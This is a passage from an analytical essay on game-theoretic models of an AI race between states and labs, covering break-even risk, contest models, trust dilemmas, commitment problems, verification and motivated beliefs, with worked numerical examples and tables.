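Such conflicts could be large. Suppose Arcadia's population would gain 1 from a safe system and lose 9 in a catastrophe, giving a break-even risk of 10 percent. Its leader would also lose 9 but would gain 4, because victory would secure the regime, so the leader's break-even risk is 31 percent. In a disaster short of extinction, a leader with guards, shelters and money might lose only 1, and would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent even with a gain of only 1. An ageing ruler who is already rich may care little about economic growth but a great deal about medicine that extends life, the benefit that raises acceptable risk most in Jones's results.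 Better evidence about the risk to the population might not restrain such a leader, though elections or rivals within the government may.

### Everyone matches the most eager competitor

In a race, caution can cost a state its chance of winning. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models this as a contest between N players who each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Player i's choice is xᵢ. A looser system is stronger, but if any player's x passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe strikes everyone. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest system. If all goes well, player i wins with probability

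xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A player that is 10 percent looser than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time when α = 3 and 95 percent when α = 30.

Each player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing safely and πᵢ for winning safely. Someone who would rather lose than run any risk of ending the world has a πᵢ of zero. Polborn thinks most people would accept some risk for a large enough prize. Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project also accepted some risk, reportedly up to about three in a million.

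A player with stricter limits than the loosest player can improve its odds of winning by relaxing them to match. This does not add to the total danger, which the loosest player has already determined, so the stricter player relaxes its limits. As a result, in any equilibrium (a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice) where players do not randomise, all are equally reckless, even if some care much less about winning.

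The player who values victory most has the strongest reason to go further, so that player's valuation, π, decides which common levels can last. A level x below the maximum can be an equilibrium only if

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε(x).

The left side is the competitive term, which reflects how much a player gains by loosening its limits slightly. On the right, ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1 percent. Players restrain themselves only where the danger of a further step outweighs the competitive gain.

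If the gain from victory is a tenth of the loss from catastrophe (π = 0.1), the competitive term is 0.024α with two players and 0.016α with five. Polborn converts such figures into probabilities by assuming that the risk rises in proportion to x. The table shows the resulting probabilities beside the earlier figures for the unilateralist's curse.

| Number of players | Competitive term | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 | Chance of a wrong action under the curse |
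|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024α | 7% | 42% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.018α | 5% | 35% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.016α | 4% | 32% | 58% |
| 20 | 0.005α | 1% | 12% | 97% |

Adding competitors has opposite effects on the two problems, though the sizes of these effects can't be compared. It makes the unilateralist's curse worse, but Polborn's contest is most dangerous with only two players. With more rivals, a small step is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it. If the United States and China are the only serious competitors, the danger from the contest is therefore at its greatest, even though the curse is near its mildest.

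In a decisive contest between two players, a player who could exchange certain defeat for certain victory would accept at most a 9 percent chance of catastrophe. Yet when α = 30, both players end up accepting a 42 percent chance, even though neither has misjudged the risk. Each expects a payoff of about −0.39, when both could have had 0.05 by staying safe. These are the least dangerous equilibria, and it is always also an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible.

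Adding states makes the competition safer only if the new states are no more eager to win than the existing ones, and if the most eager state values victory no more than it fears the loss. In reality, states vary in how eager they are. If five states compete and the most eager one values victory at more than about 0.15 of the loss, instead of 0.1, the competitive term is higher than it was with two states. A larger group is more likely to include such a state, much as it is more likely to include one with a very mistaken estimate.

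Polborn's result also makes it harder to infer states' motives from their conduct, because two states may run equal risks when one is eager to win and the other is only keeping up. Even if each state fully believed the other's promise of restraint, it would still want to go slightly beyond a fully safe level, since the first small step adds almost no risk and improves its odds of winning.

### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

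An example shows how wide Tan's "suicide region" can be. Suppose that deployment costs 1, that it carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100, and that second place is worth zero. The prize must be worth at least (1 + 0.1 × 100)/0.9, or 12.2, to make up for the deploying state's expected losses. It need only be worth 1/0.9, or 1.1, to make going first better than coming second, because the state that comes second faces the same 10 percent chance of losing 100.

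If the prize is worth between 1.1 and 12.2, each state wants to deploy even though it expects to be worse off for it. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 23.3 but does not change the lower one. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

Dropping the assumption that restraint leaves the total risk unchanged gives a more general rule. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if Arcadia goes first, and q the chance if it waits. D is the cost of catastrophe, W the value of winning and S the value of coming second. Leaving aside the cost of deployment, waiting is better for Arcadia if

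(p − q)D > (1 − p)W − (1 − q)S.

Tan's basic model sets q equal to p, so the left side is zero whatever D is. But the size of the catastrophe matters whenever restraint lowers the risk. Suppose p is 10 percent, second place is worth nothing and catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good. Waiting is then better only if it removes more than the full 10 percentage points of risk, which is impossible. If catastrophe is 100 times as bad, waiting needs to remove just 0.9 points, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, less than a tenth of a point.

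Restraint could also make things worse if it lets a state with a more dangerous system go first. Arcadia may believe that its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that Ruritania's has a 20 percent chance. If D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 100, Arcadia gains an extra benefit of 10 from going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The more Arcadia fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. If Ruritania believes that its own system is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and an honest error is making a conflict of interest worse.

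Tan assumes that the race is already under way and contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, states choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. So the assumption that restraint changes nothing may be reasonable in the last weeks before deployment, but much less so years earlier, when one state's restraint could still affect its rival's plans.

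### Prizes and shared hazard among laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much restraint by a single competitor could achieve, using a model of competing AI laboratories, not states. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The period of greatest danger starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations.

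If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. By the comparison above, a competitor facing those odds should hold back if catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, even if racing guaranteed victory and restraint guaranteed a worthless second place. Gan adds together the hazards from all three labs, so most of the fall comes from the danger that the restrained lab no longer creates. Tan's result differs mainly because all the risk in that model comes from a single deployment, so one competitor's withdrawal removes none of it.

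The labs in Gan's model race for two reasons. The first is private gain, since a lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed does to all three. Gan removes each reason in turn to see how the labs behave without it.

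| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only the remaining 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the harm is three times as willing to take risks for any given advantage, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average, so the hazard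 externality becomes the larger cause.

These shares depend partly on how Gan set up the model. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and the other motives could not account for so much speed. The labs also lose only their commercial value in a catastrophe, while a government that cared about its citizens' lives would have far more to lose besides the prize. When Gan reduces the prize from half to a quarter of what is at stake for the industry, the risk from racing drops to 49 percent. States might therefore race less than labs do, unless they also value victory more highly.

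Gan's results also differ from Polborn's on how the number of competitors affects risk. In one version of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. As labs join, each is responsible for a smaller share of the total hazard and has less reason to slow down. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Two competitors are therefore the worst case only if the risk depends on the most reckless one rather than on the combined danger from all of them.

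### Laggards who would rather gamble than lose

States can also choose differently because one is ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy what it has. Both states lose 1 in a disaster. If one wins safely, the other loses an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity, so even bitter rivals in this model would rather the other won safely than suffer a disaster.

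In a simplified example, Arcadia is behind and rates the harm of losing at 0.6, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1. If it waits, it will certainly lose. If it deploys an immature system now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of failing and losing anyway. The expected harm of deploying is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 from waiting, so Arcadia prefers to deploy. Ruritania, which is ahead, may agree that the immature system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and still prefer to wait, because it expects to have a safer version soon.

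Arcadia would wait and accept defeat if it minded losing less. With enmity at 0.1, its expected loss would be 0.15 from deploying and 0.1 from waiting. It would also wait if its system were too weak. With enmity at 0.6 and a 5 percent chance of winning, its expected loss would be 0.61 from deploying and 0.6 from waiting. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that a laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, but cuts corners on safety if it is both hostile and fairly capable. In the latter case, the danger can fall when the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a system it understands better. Learning how close a rival is can make states either more cautious or more reckless.

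Greater enmity never makes the race safer in their model. Making the technology safer sometimes increases the danger, because states that are holding back a powerful system as too risky may deploy it after a modest safety improvement, and the total risk can rise. Once the technology is so safe that states would deploy its most powerful version anyway, further improvements reduce the risk.

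## The view that states want restraint but cannot trust each other

Two governments can agree that an AI system would be too dangerous to build, each prefer that nobody builds it, and still race to build it. On this view, each government races because it expects the other to, not because it has misjudged the technology or wants to gamble on winning. Each would stop if it could be sure that its rival had stopped too.

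An outside observer would see the same race if the two states had conflicting interests. But given proof that its rival was holding back, a state that wants to win would use the chance to pull ahead, while one that is only afraid of losing would hold back too.

### Two games that lead to the same race

Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is Arcadia's payoff and the second is Ruritania's.

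| Prisoner's dilemma | Ruritania holds back | Ruritania races |
|---|---|---|
| Arcadia holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Arcadia races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Trust dilemma | Ruritania holds back | Ruritania races |
|---|---|---|
| Arcadia holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Arcadia races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in the trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, come from *The Manhattan Trap*. The two tables differ only in the payoff to a state that races while the other holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 12, so Arcadia does better by racing whatever Ruritania does, and even a perfectly reliable promise of restraint from Ruritania would not stop it. In the trust dilemma it is 2, so Arcadia prefers to hold back if Ruritania does. But mutual racing is stable in both games, because a state that holds back alone gets nothing.

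Let r be the probability that Arcadia gives to Ruritania holding back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10r to Arcadia, and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Arcadia should therefore hold back if

10r > 1 + r, or r > 1/9.

A state that prefers mutual restraint to racing alone needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 11r and restraint is worth 10r, where r is the state's confidence that its rival will hold back, so racing is better at any level of confidence.

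More generally, let a be what Arcadia loses by holding back when Ruritania races, and b what it loses by racing when Ruritania holds back. Arcadia should hold back if r is greater than a/(a + b). Here a is 1 and b is 8. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0, a would be 21, and Arcadia would need to be 72 percent confident that Ruritania would hold back. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) considers this fear of exploitation the strongest reason why states that want peace arm against each other.

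*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that states need only limited confidence in each other because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But the confidence they need also depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If the payoff from holding back alone falls from 0 to −20, the confidence Arcadia needs rises from 11 to 72 percent, even though the gap between mutual restraint and a race stays at 9 points.

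### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case that the United States should race to build superintelligence. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous for the states in it, for three reasons.

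One danger is war. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong motive to attack the leader's project before it is complete. The leader could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

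Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Such a large advantage would probably require AI to improve very quickly, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

Even a system that obeyed its operators would threaten the country that built it, because they could use it to overpower everyone else at home. An American victory could therefore end American democracy. Given all three dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma.

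One of their own examples shows how much confidence this might require. The United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 percent. That means it would need more than 90 percent confidence in China's restraint, compared with 11 percent in the payoff table.

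The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If these added 20 percentage points to the risk that building leads to an equally bad outcome, 70 percent confidence would be enough. The example also places the United States at the last step before success, when stopping means giving up a nearly certain lead. An agreement might need less trust years earlier, when a state that discovered cheating would still have time to respond.

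A more basic objection is that what is best for a country's citizens may not be best for the state that acts for them. Concentrated power benefits those who gain it while endangering those who lose it. If Arcadia's citizens have the payoffs in the trust dilemma but its leaders value racing alone at 12, the leaders, who make the decision, face a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that profit from faster development could also push a government toward racing.

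Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek only survival and security. Their argument is therefore strongest against people who say that a peaceful country must race to protect itself. It is weaker when applied to a government that wants to dominate other countries, or whose leaders want to dominate their own.

### How the danger changes the game

The level of risk that states agree on can determine which of the two games they are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, and that a side that builds it alone either wins or loses control. If both build, the essay assumes that each has an even chance of finishing first and that the winner's system determines what happens to both.

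Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the agreed risk is below the break-even risk, which is 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. States are in a prisoner's dilemma below the break-even risk and in a trust dilemma above it. The table applies the essay's model with a break-even risk of 10 percent, assuming that defeat is as bad as victory is good.

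| Agreed risk of losing control | Value of racing alone | Type of game | Confidence a state needs in its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.20 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 12% | −0.20 | Trust dilemma | 81% |
| 20% | −1.00 | Trust dilemma | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | Trust dilemma | 11% |

Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore move states from one game to the other, and once they are in a trust dilemma, each further increase in the agreed risk reduces the trust they need to hold back. If Arcadia were only 30 percent confident that Ruritania would hold back, it would race at an agreed risk of 20 percent but hold back at 50 percent, even if it had learned nothing new about Ruritania.

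In this model, fear of defeat cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is sure its rival will show restraint has no reason to fear defeat. But that fear does make trust harder. If defeat is five times as bad as victory is good, a state facing a 20 percent risk needs to be 71 percent confident of its rival's restraint, instead of 44 percent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result. In its model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by giving safety less priority. The country that develops AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. At the same pace they have equal chances, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has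 only a chance x of developing AGI. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from accidents, misuse and war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, both mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are stable. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, accelerating alone brings an advantage of 2.4. With a cost of 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does, but with a cost of 3, each prefers to keep to the baseline if the other does.

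Their payoffs also imply that a country should hold back if its confidence that its rival will do the same is greater than the advantage of accelerating divided by the cost. It needs 80 percent confidence when the cost is 3, 40 percent when it is 6, and 10 percent when it is 24. But a country that is certain its rival will accelerate should do so too, however large the cost, because the model assumes that both countries bear the full cost as soon as either accelerates. The same assumption makes the size of the catastrophe irrelevant in Tan's model.

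Faster development can also bring returns before anyone reaches AGI. In a version of their model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues give each country a return on its investment for every round that ends without AGI. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, the cost is again 3, and the countries must commit to one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable only if accelerating alone earns less than about 0.07 extra per round. That amount is small compared with the 10 points for being first, but it adds up over the rounds. Commercial profits could therefore undermine restraint even between states that are not tempted by the prize for being first.

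### When one state is ahead

The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that pauses may still win safely, also lets one state start ahead of the other, which produces four possible cases. The table applies their formulas when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The ranges show the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

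| Leader's chance of winning if both behave alike | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 60% | Below 2.1 | Never | 2.1 to 6.9 | Above 6.9 |
| 80% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.1 | Never | Above 3.1 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | Above 3.7 |

Both states race when they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, and both pause when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh everything else. Between these extremes, states of similar strength face a problem of trust. For equally matched states, if losing control of AI is 5 times as bad as winning is good, each should pause when it is at least 20 percent confident that the other will pause too. If losing control is only twice as bad as winning is good, each needs to be about 79 percent confident.

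A large lead removes the problem of trust but can create a conflict of interest. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both states move at the same pace. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still has a 67 percent chance, and it avoids the risk of losing control of its own system. By racing, the laggard raises its chance from 10 to 33 percent. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Assurances from the leader would not change this, because the laggard already expects it to pause.

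The next table sorts the quantities in these models into beliefs, which evidence could change, and payoffs.

| Model | Beliefs | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Chance of being first at the baseline pace; chance that acceleration causes a disaster | Value of being first or second; harm from a disaster |
| Roussel and colleagues | Size of the leader's advantage; uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible; risk from racing | Value of winning compared with losing safely; harm from losing control |

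The division is not exact. Abraham and colleagues combine the chance of a disaster and the harm it would do into a single cost, c. The value of winning also depends partly on how much military power superintelligence would bring, which is a factual question.

The table omits a state's confidence in its rival because neither model includes it as a parameter. In a trust dilemma, however, that confidence decides whether states pause or race, so two governments could agree on every quantity in the table and still race.

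Better information can also weaken the case for restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states should pause together once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Doubling the measure of technological uncertainty lowers that threshold to 0.8. It also lowers the threshold at which each state should pause even if its rival races, from 8.9 to 2.2. States gain less from cutting corners when nobody knows whether superintelligence is within reach. Proof that it was feasible could therefore make a race more likely, even if the estimated risk stayed the same.

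Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly. They cite opinion polls, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of greater concern, but the cost matters in the model only relative to the value of winning, and governments may also have come to value winning more.

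### Why agreeing on the facts may not be enough

Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to.

Governments make this worse when they assume that others can see their peaceful intentions. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression, and suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. A government that reasons like this will take a rival's defensive response as proof of hostility and arm further.

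A government may also fail to consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. A government that asks only whether it would rather win or lose an AI race makes the same omission.

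The dilemma is milder when defensive weapons, such as fortresses, look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other. Few such distinctions exist in AI, since people can use a model that finds software flaws to repair those flaws or to exploit them.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that such mistrust is a serious obstacle when coordination is the only problem. If two states both prefer restraint, they should be able to talk and agree on it. This is an important objection to calling the AI race a trust dilemma, because there are only two main competitors and they can talk to each other. If they still race, perhaps one would rather win than see both hold back. Or perhaps both want restraint but neither can tell whether the other does, since a state planning to cheat would give the same assurances as an honest one.

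Even when neither state has misread the other, they may face what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Both can see a bargain they prefer to conflict, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, and nobody can force it to keep its word. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because a victim killed by the first betrayal cannot retaliate. A decisive advantage in AI might likewise leave the other state unable to retaliate.

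Commitment problems also arise when power is shifting. Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania are equally strong and dividing something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A war would cost Ruritania 0.5, and the winner would take everything. By next year, AI will raise Arcadia's chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 percent.

If Ruritania fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, Arcadia can offer it at most all of this year's 1. From next year, by Fearon's formula, Ruritania will be so weak that Arcadia will have to give it only 0.05 a year, which is worth 0.45 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.45. A permanent equal split would give each state 5, which both prefer to war, but Arcadia cannot commit to keeping the split once it is stronger.

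Both governments in this example know all the facts and fully understand each other's motives. Ruritania fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even though it expects no attack. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind several kinds of commitment problem. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats commitment problems as the more important cause of a possible war.

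The size of the shift is uncertain, however. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to cancel out a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. The defender could use decoys, for example, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a state that loses the race can still protect itself, so it needs less confidence in its rival to hold back. But superintelligence would then also bring less of the decisive military advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume.

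### Mistakes about AI and mistakes about rivals

A government can be wrong about the technology, for example by putting the risk of losing control at 5 percent when it is really 20. It can also be wrong about its rival. In the table of agreed risks, a state facing a 20 percent risk must be at least 44 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If Arcadia faces that risk and puts the chance that Ruritania will hold back at 30 percent, it races. If Ruritania is in fact looking for a reason to stop and the true chance is 90 percent, Arcadia has made an honest error, but another study of AI safety would not correct it unless the study changed the estimated risk.

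Mistaken beliefs about a rival can be self-fulfilling. If Ruritania is equally doubtful about Arcadia, it races too, and each government sees its fears confirmed. Each correctly expected the other to race but was wrong about what the other wanted. Records of the race itself would then be poor evidence of either side's motives.

The two kinds of mistake can also overlap, because a government has to judge how far its rival's technology has advanced. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that a state may act because it believes its rival is close to a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon is possible. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to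 neglect safety and security.

Verification is the natural remedy for doubts about a rival because it leaves the payoffs alone and changes the confidence. It does not have to be perfect. Suppose Arcadia needs 80 percent confidence, as in the RAND model with a cost of 3, and begins with 50. Inspectors always clear an honest state and catch a cheating one 80 percent of the time. After a clean report, Arcadia's confidence rises to

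0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 percent,

and it can hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma the same report would only tell Arcadia that it had an opportunity to get ahead. Inspection helps there only if it lets the other side answer cheating with a penalty large enough to matter.

Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project fairly easily. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks. They acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

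They also expect such a project to be separate from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors would not have to examine much else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less optimistic about AGI, arguing in their chapter of the volume that civilian and military AI are often identical and deeply intertwined, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Current AI development supports their concern, because a superintelligence might be the next version of a product that a company already sells.

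Reassurance can also work by reducing the harm a state suffers if it trusts the wrong state. Jervis notes that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival would have less reason to strike first. A state leading in AI could similarly guarantee others a share of the benefits or access to its systems. In the version of the trust dilemma where holding back alone was worth −20, a guarantee that raised this to 0 would cut the confidence a state needs to hold back from 72 to 11 percent. But the guarantee must be hard to withdraw, or it runs into the same commitment problem. The leading state could make it more credible by handing over some of its computing power in advance.

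Jervis also recommends splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before risking much. For AI, two states might first pause a single type of training run and go further only after inspections. But inspectors can report only what a state is doing now, and its leaders may later change their minds or be replaced.

Reassurance is dangerous when the rival is ambitious rather than afraid. In the 1930s, Britain treated Hitler's Germany as an insecure country with limited grievances, partly because many in Britain believed that needless hostility had caused the previous war. A state that makes this mistake about AI may hold back while its rival races, which is its worst outcome in both payoff tables.

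## The view that interests distort what states believe

The fourth view holds that a larger prize both raises the risk a state will accept and lowers its estimate of the risk it faces. The break-even rule includes only the first effect. On this view, a government that stands to gain from building an AI system tends to sincerely believe that the system is safe.

### How a prize can bend an estimate

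A motivated belief is a sincere belief shaped by what the believer would gain if it were true. A government that privately puts the risk at 20 percent but announces 5 percent is lying, and it still uses 20 percent for its own decisions. Deliberately exaggerating the danger of a rival's system is also lying. A government with a motivated belief uses 5 percent in its secret memoranda as well as its speeches, so American or Chinese officials who call their own country's AI safe could be either lying or expressing a motivated belief.

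Motivated beliefs also differ from the random errors behind the unilateralist's curse, because they are biased towards what suits the believer, and this bias may grow with the stakes.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state underestimates the risk by 2 percentage points for each unit of B, its gain from a safe system. If the true risk is p, the state builds when

p − 0.02B < B/(B + L), or p < B/(B + L) + 0.02B.

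The table applies this rule to a state that would lose 9 in a catastrophe.

| Gain from a safe system (B) | Break-even risk | Underestimate | Highest true risk at which it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 points | 12% |
| 2.25 | 20% | 4.5 points | 24.5% |
| 4 | 31% | 8 points | 39% |

A larger gain raises the risk a state will accept and also lowers the risk it perceives. If Arcadia has a gain of 2.25 and the true risk is 23 percent, building is worth −0.34 to it. But Arcadia believes the risk is 18.5 percent, which makes building seem worth 0.17, so it builds. The error is honest, but Arcadia would not have made it if the gain had been smaller.

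The curse model assumes that errors average zero, which excludes the possibility that interests distort what states believe. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes the same assumption in Priest and Klein's older model of lawsuits, where the two sides go to court because their independent, unbiased estimates happen to differ.

Without that assumption, pooling estimates can fail. The next table shows the chance of a wrong action when agents follow the average of their estimates and all overrate the action by the same amount. As in the earlier example, the action has a true value of −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1.

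| Number of agents | No bias | Bias of 0.5 | Bias of 1 | Bias of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 8% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 5 | 1% | 13% | 50% | 87% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% |

Averaging agents' estimates removes the random error but not the bias, so once the bias is larger than the harm, consulting more agents makes the wrong decision more likely.

If agents have opposed interests, their biases may cancel out. But the United States and China both stand to gain from building advanced AI, so both would be biased toward believing that someone can build it safely. Each would also be biased toward believing that its own system is safer than the other's, which could give both governments the motive for going first that Tan calls the saviour premium.

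### One case file, two predictions

The best evidence that interests distort beliefs comes from bargaining experiments that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran in the 1990s. Two people play the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision in Texas. Both read the same 27 pages of case materials, and each knows that the other has read them. Before they negotiate, each predicts what a judge who saw the same materials awarded and names a fair settlement.

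They then have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a settlement costs each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applies. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version in which $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar, and participants earned another dollar if their prediction came within $5,000 of the award. They therefore had a small incentive to predict accurately and none to exaggerate.

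The first experiment, published in 1993, involved 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that the plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did, a gap of almost half the actual award. The settlement the plaintiffs considered fair was $17,709 higher than the one the defendants did. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

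Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, repeated the experiment with 98 business students and tested a remedy. After reading the file, half of the pairs received a short note about how people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and each person in those pairs then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No intervention | Each side lists its own weaknesses |
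|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Across both groups, the average gap was $6,562 among pairs that settled and $41,800 among those that did not.

A large gap between the two sides' predictions might prevent a settlement, but stubborn people may also both make more extreme predictions and settle less often. To separate these explanations, a 1995 experiment varied when people learned their roles. Some knew from the start whether they were plaintiff or defendant. Others learned their role just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their predictions. Babcock and colleagues report that those who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias and settled more often. The bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading and weighing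 the evidence.

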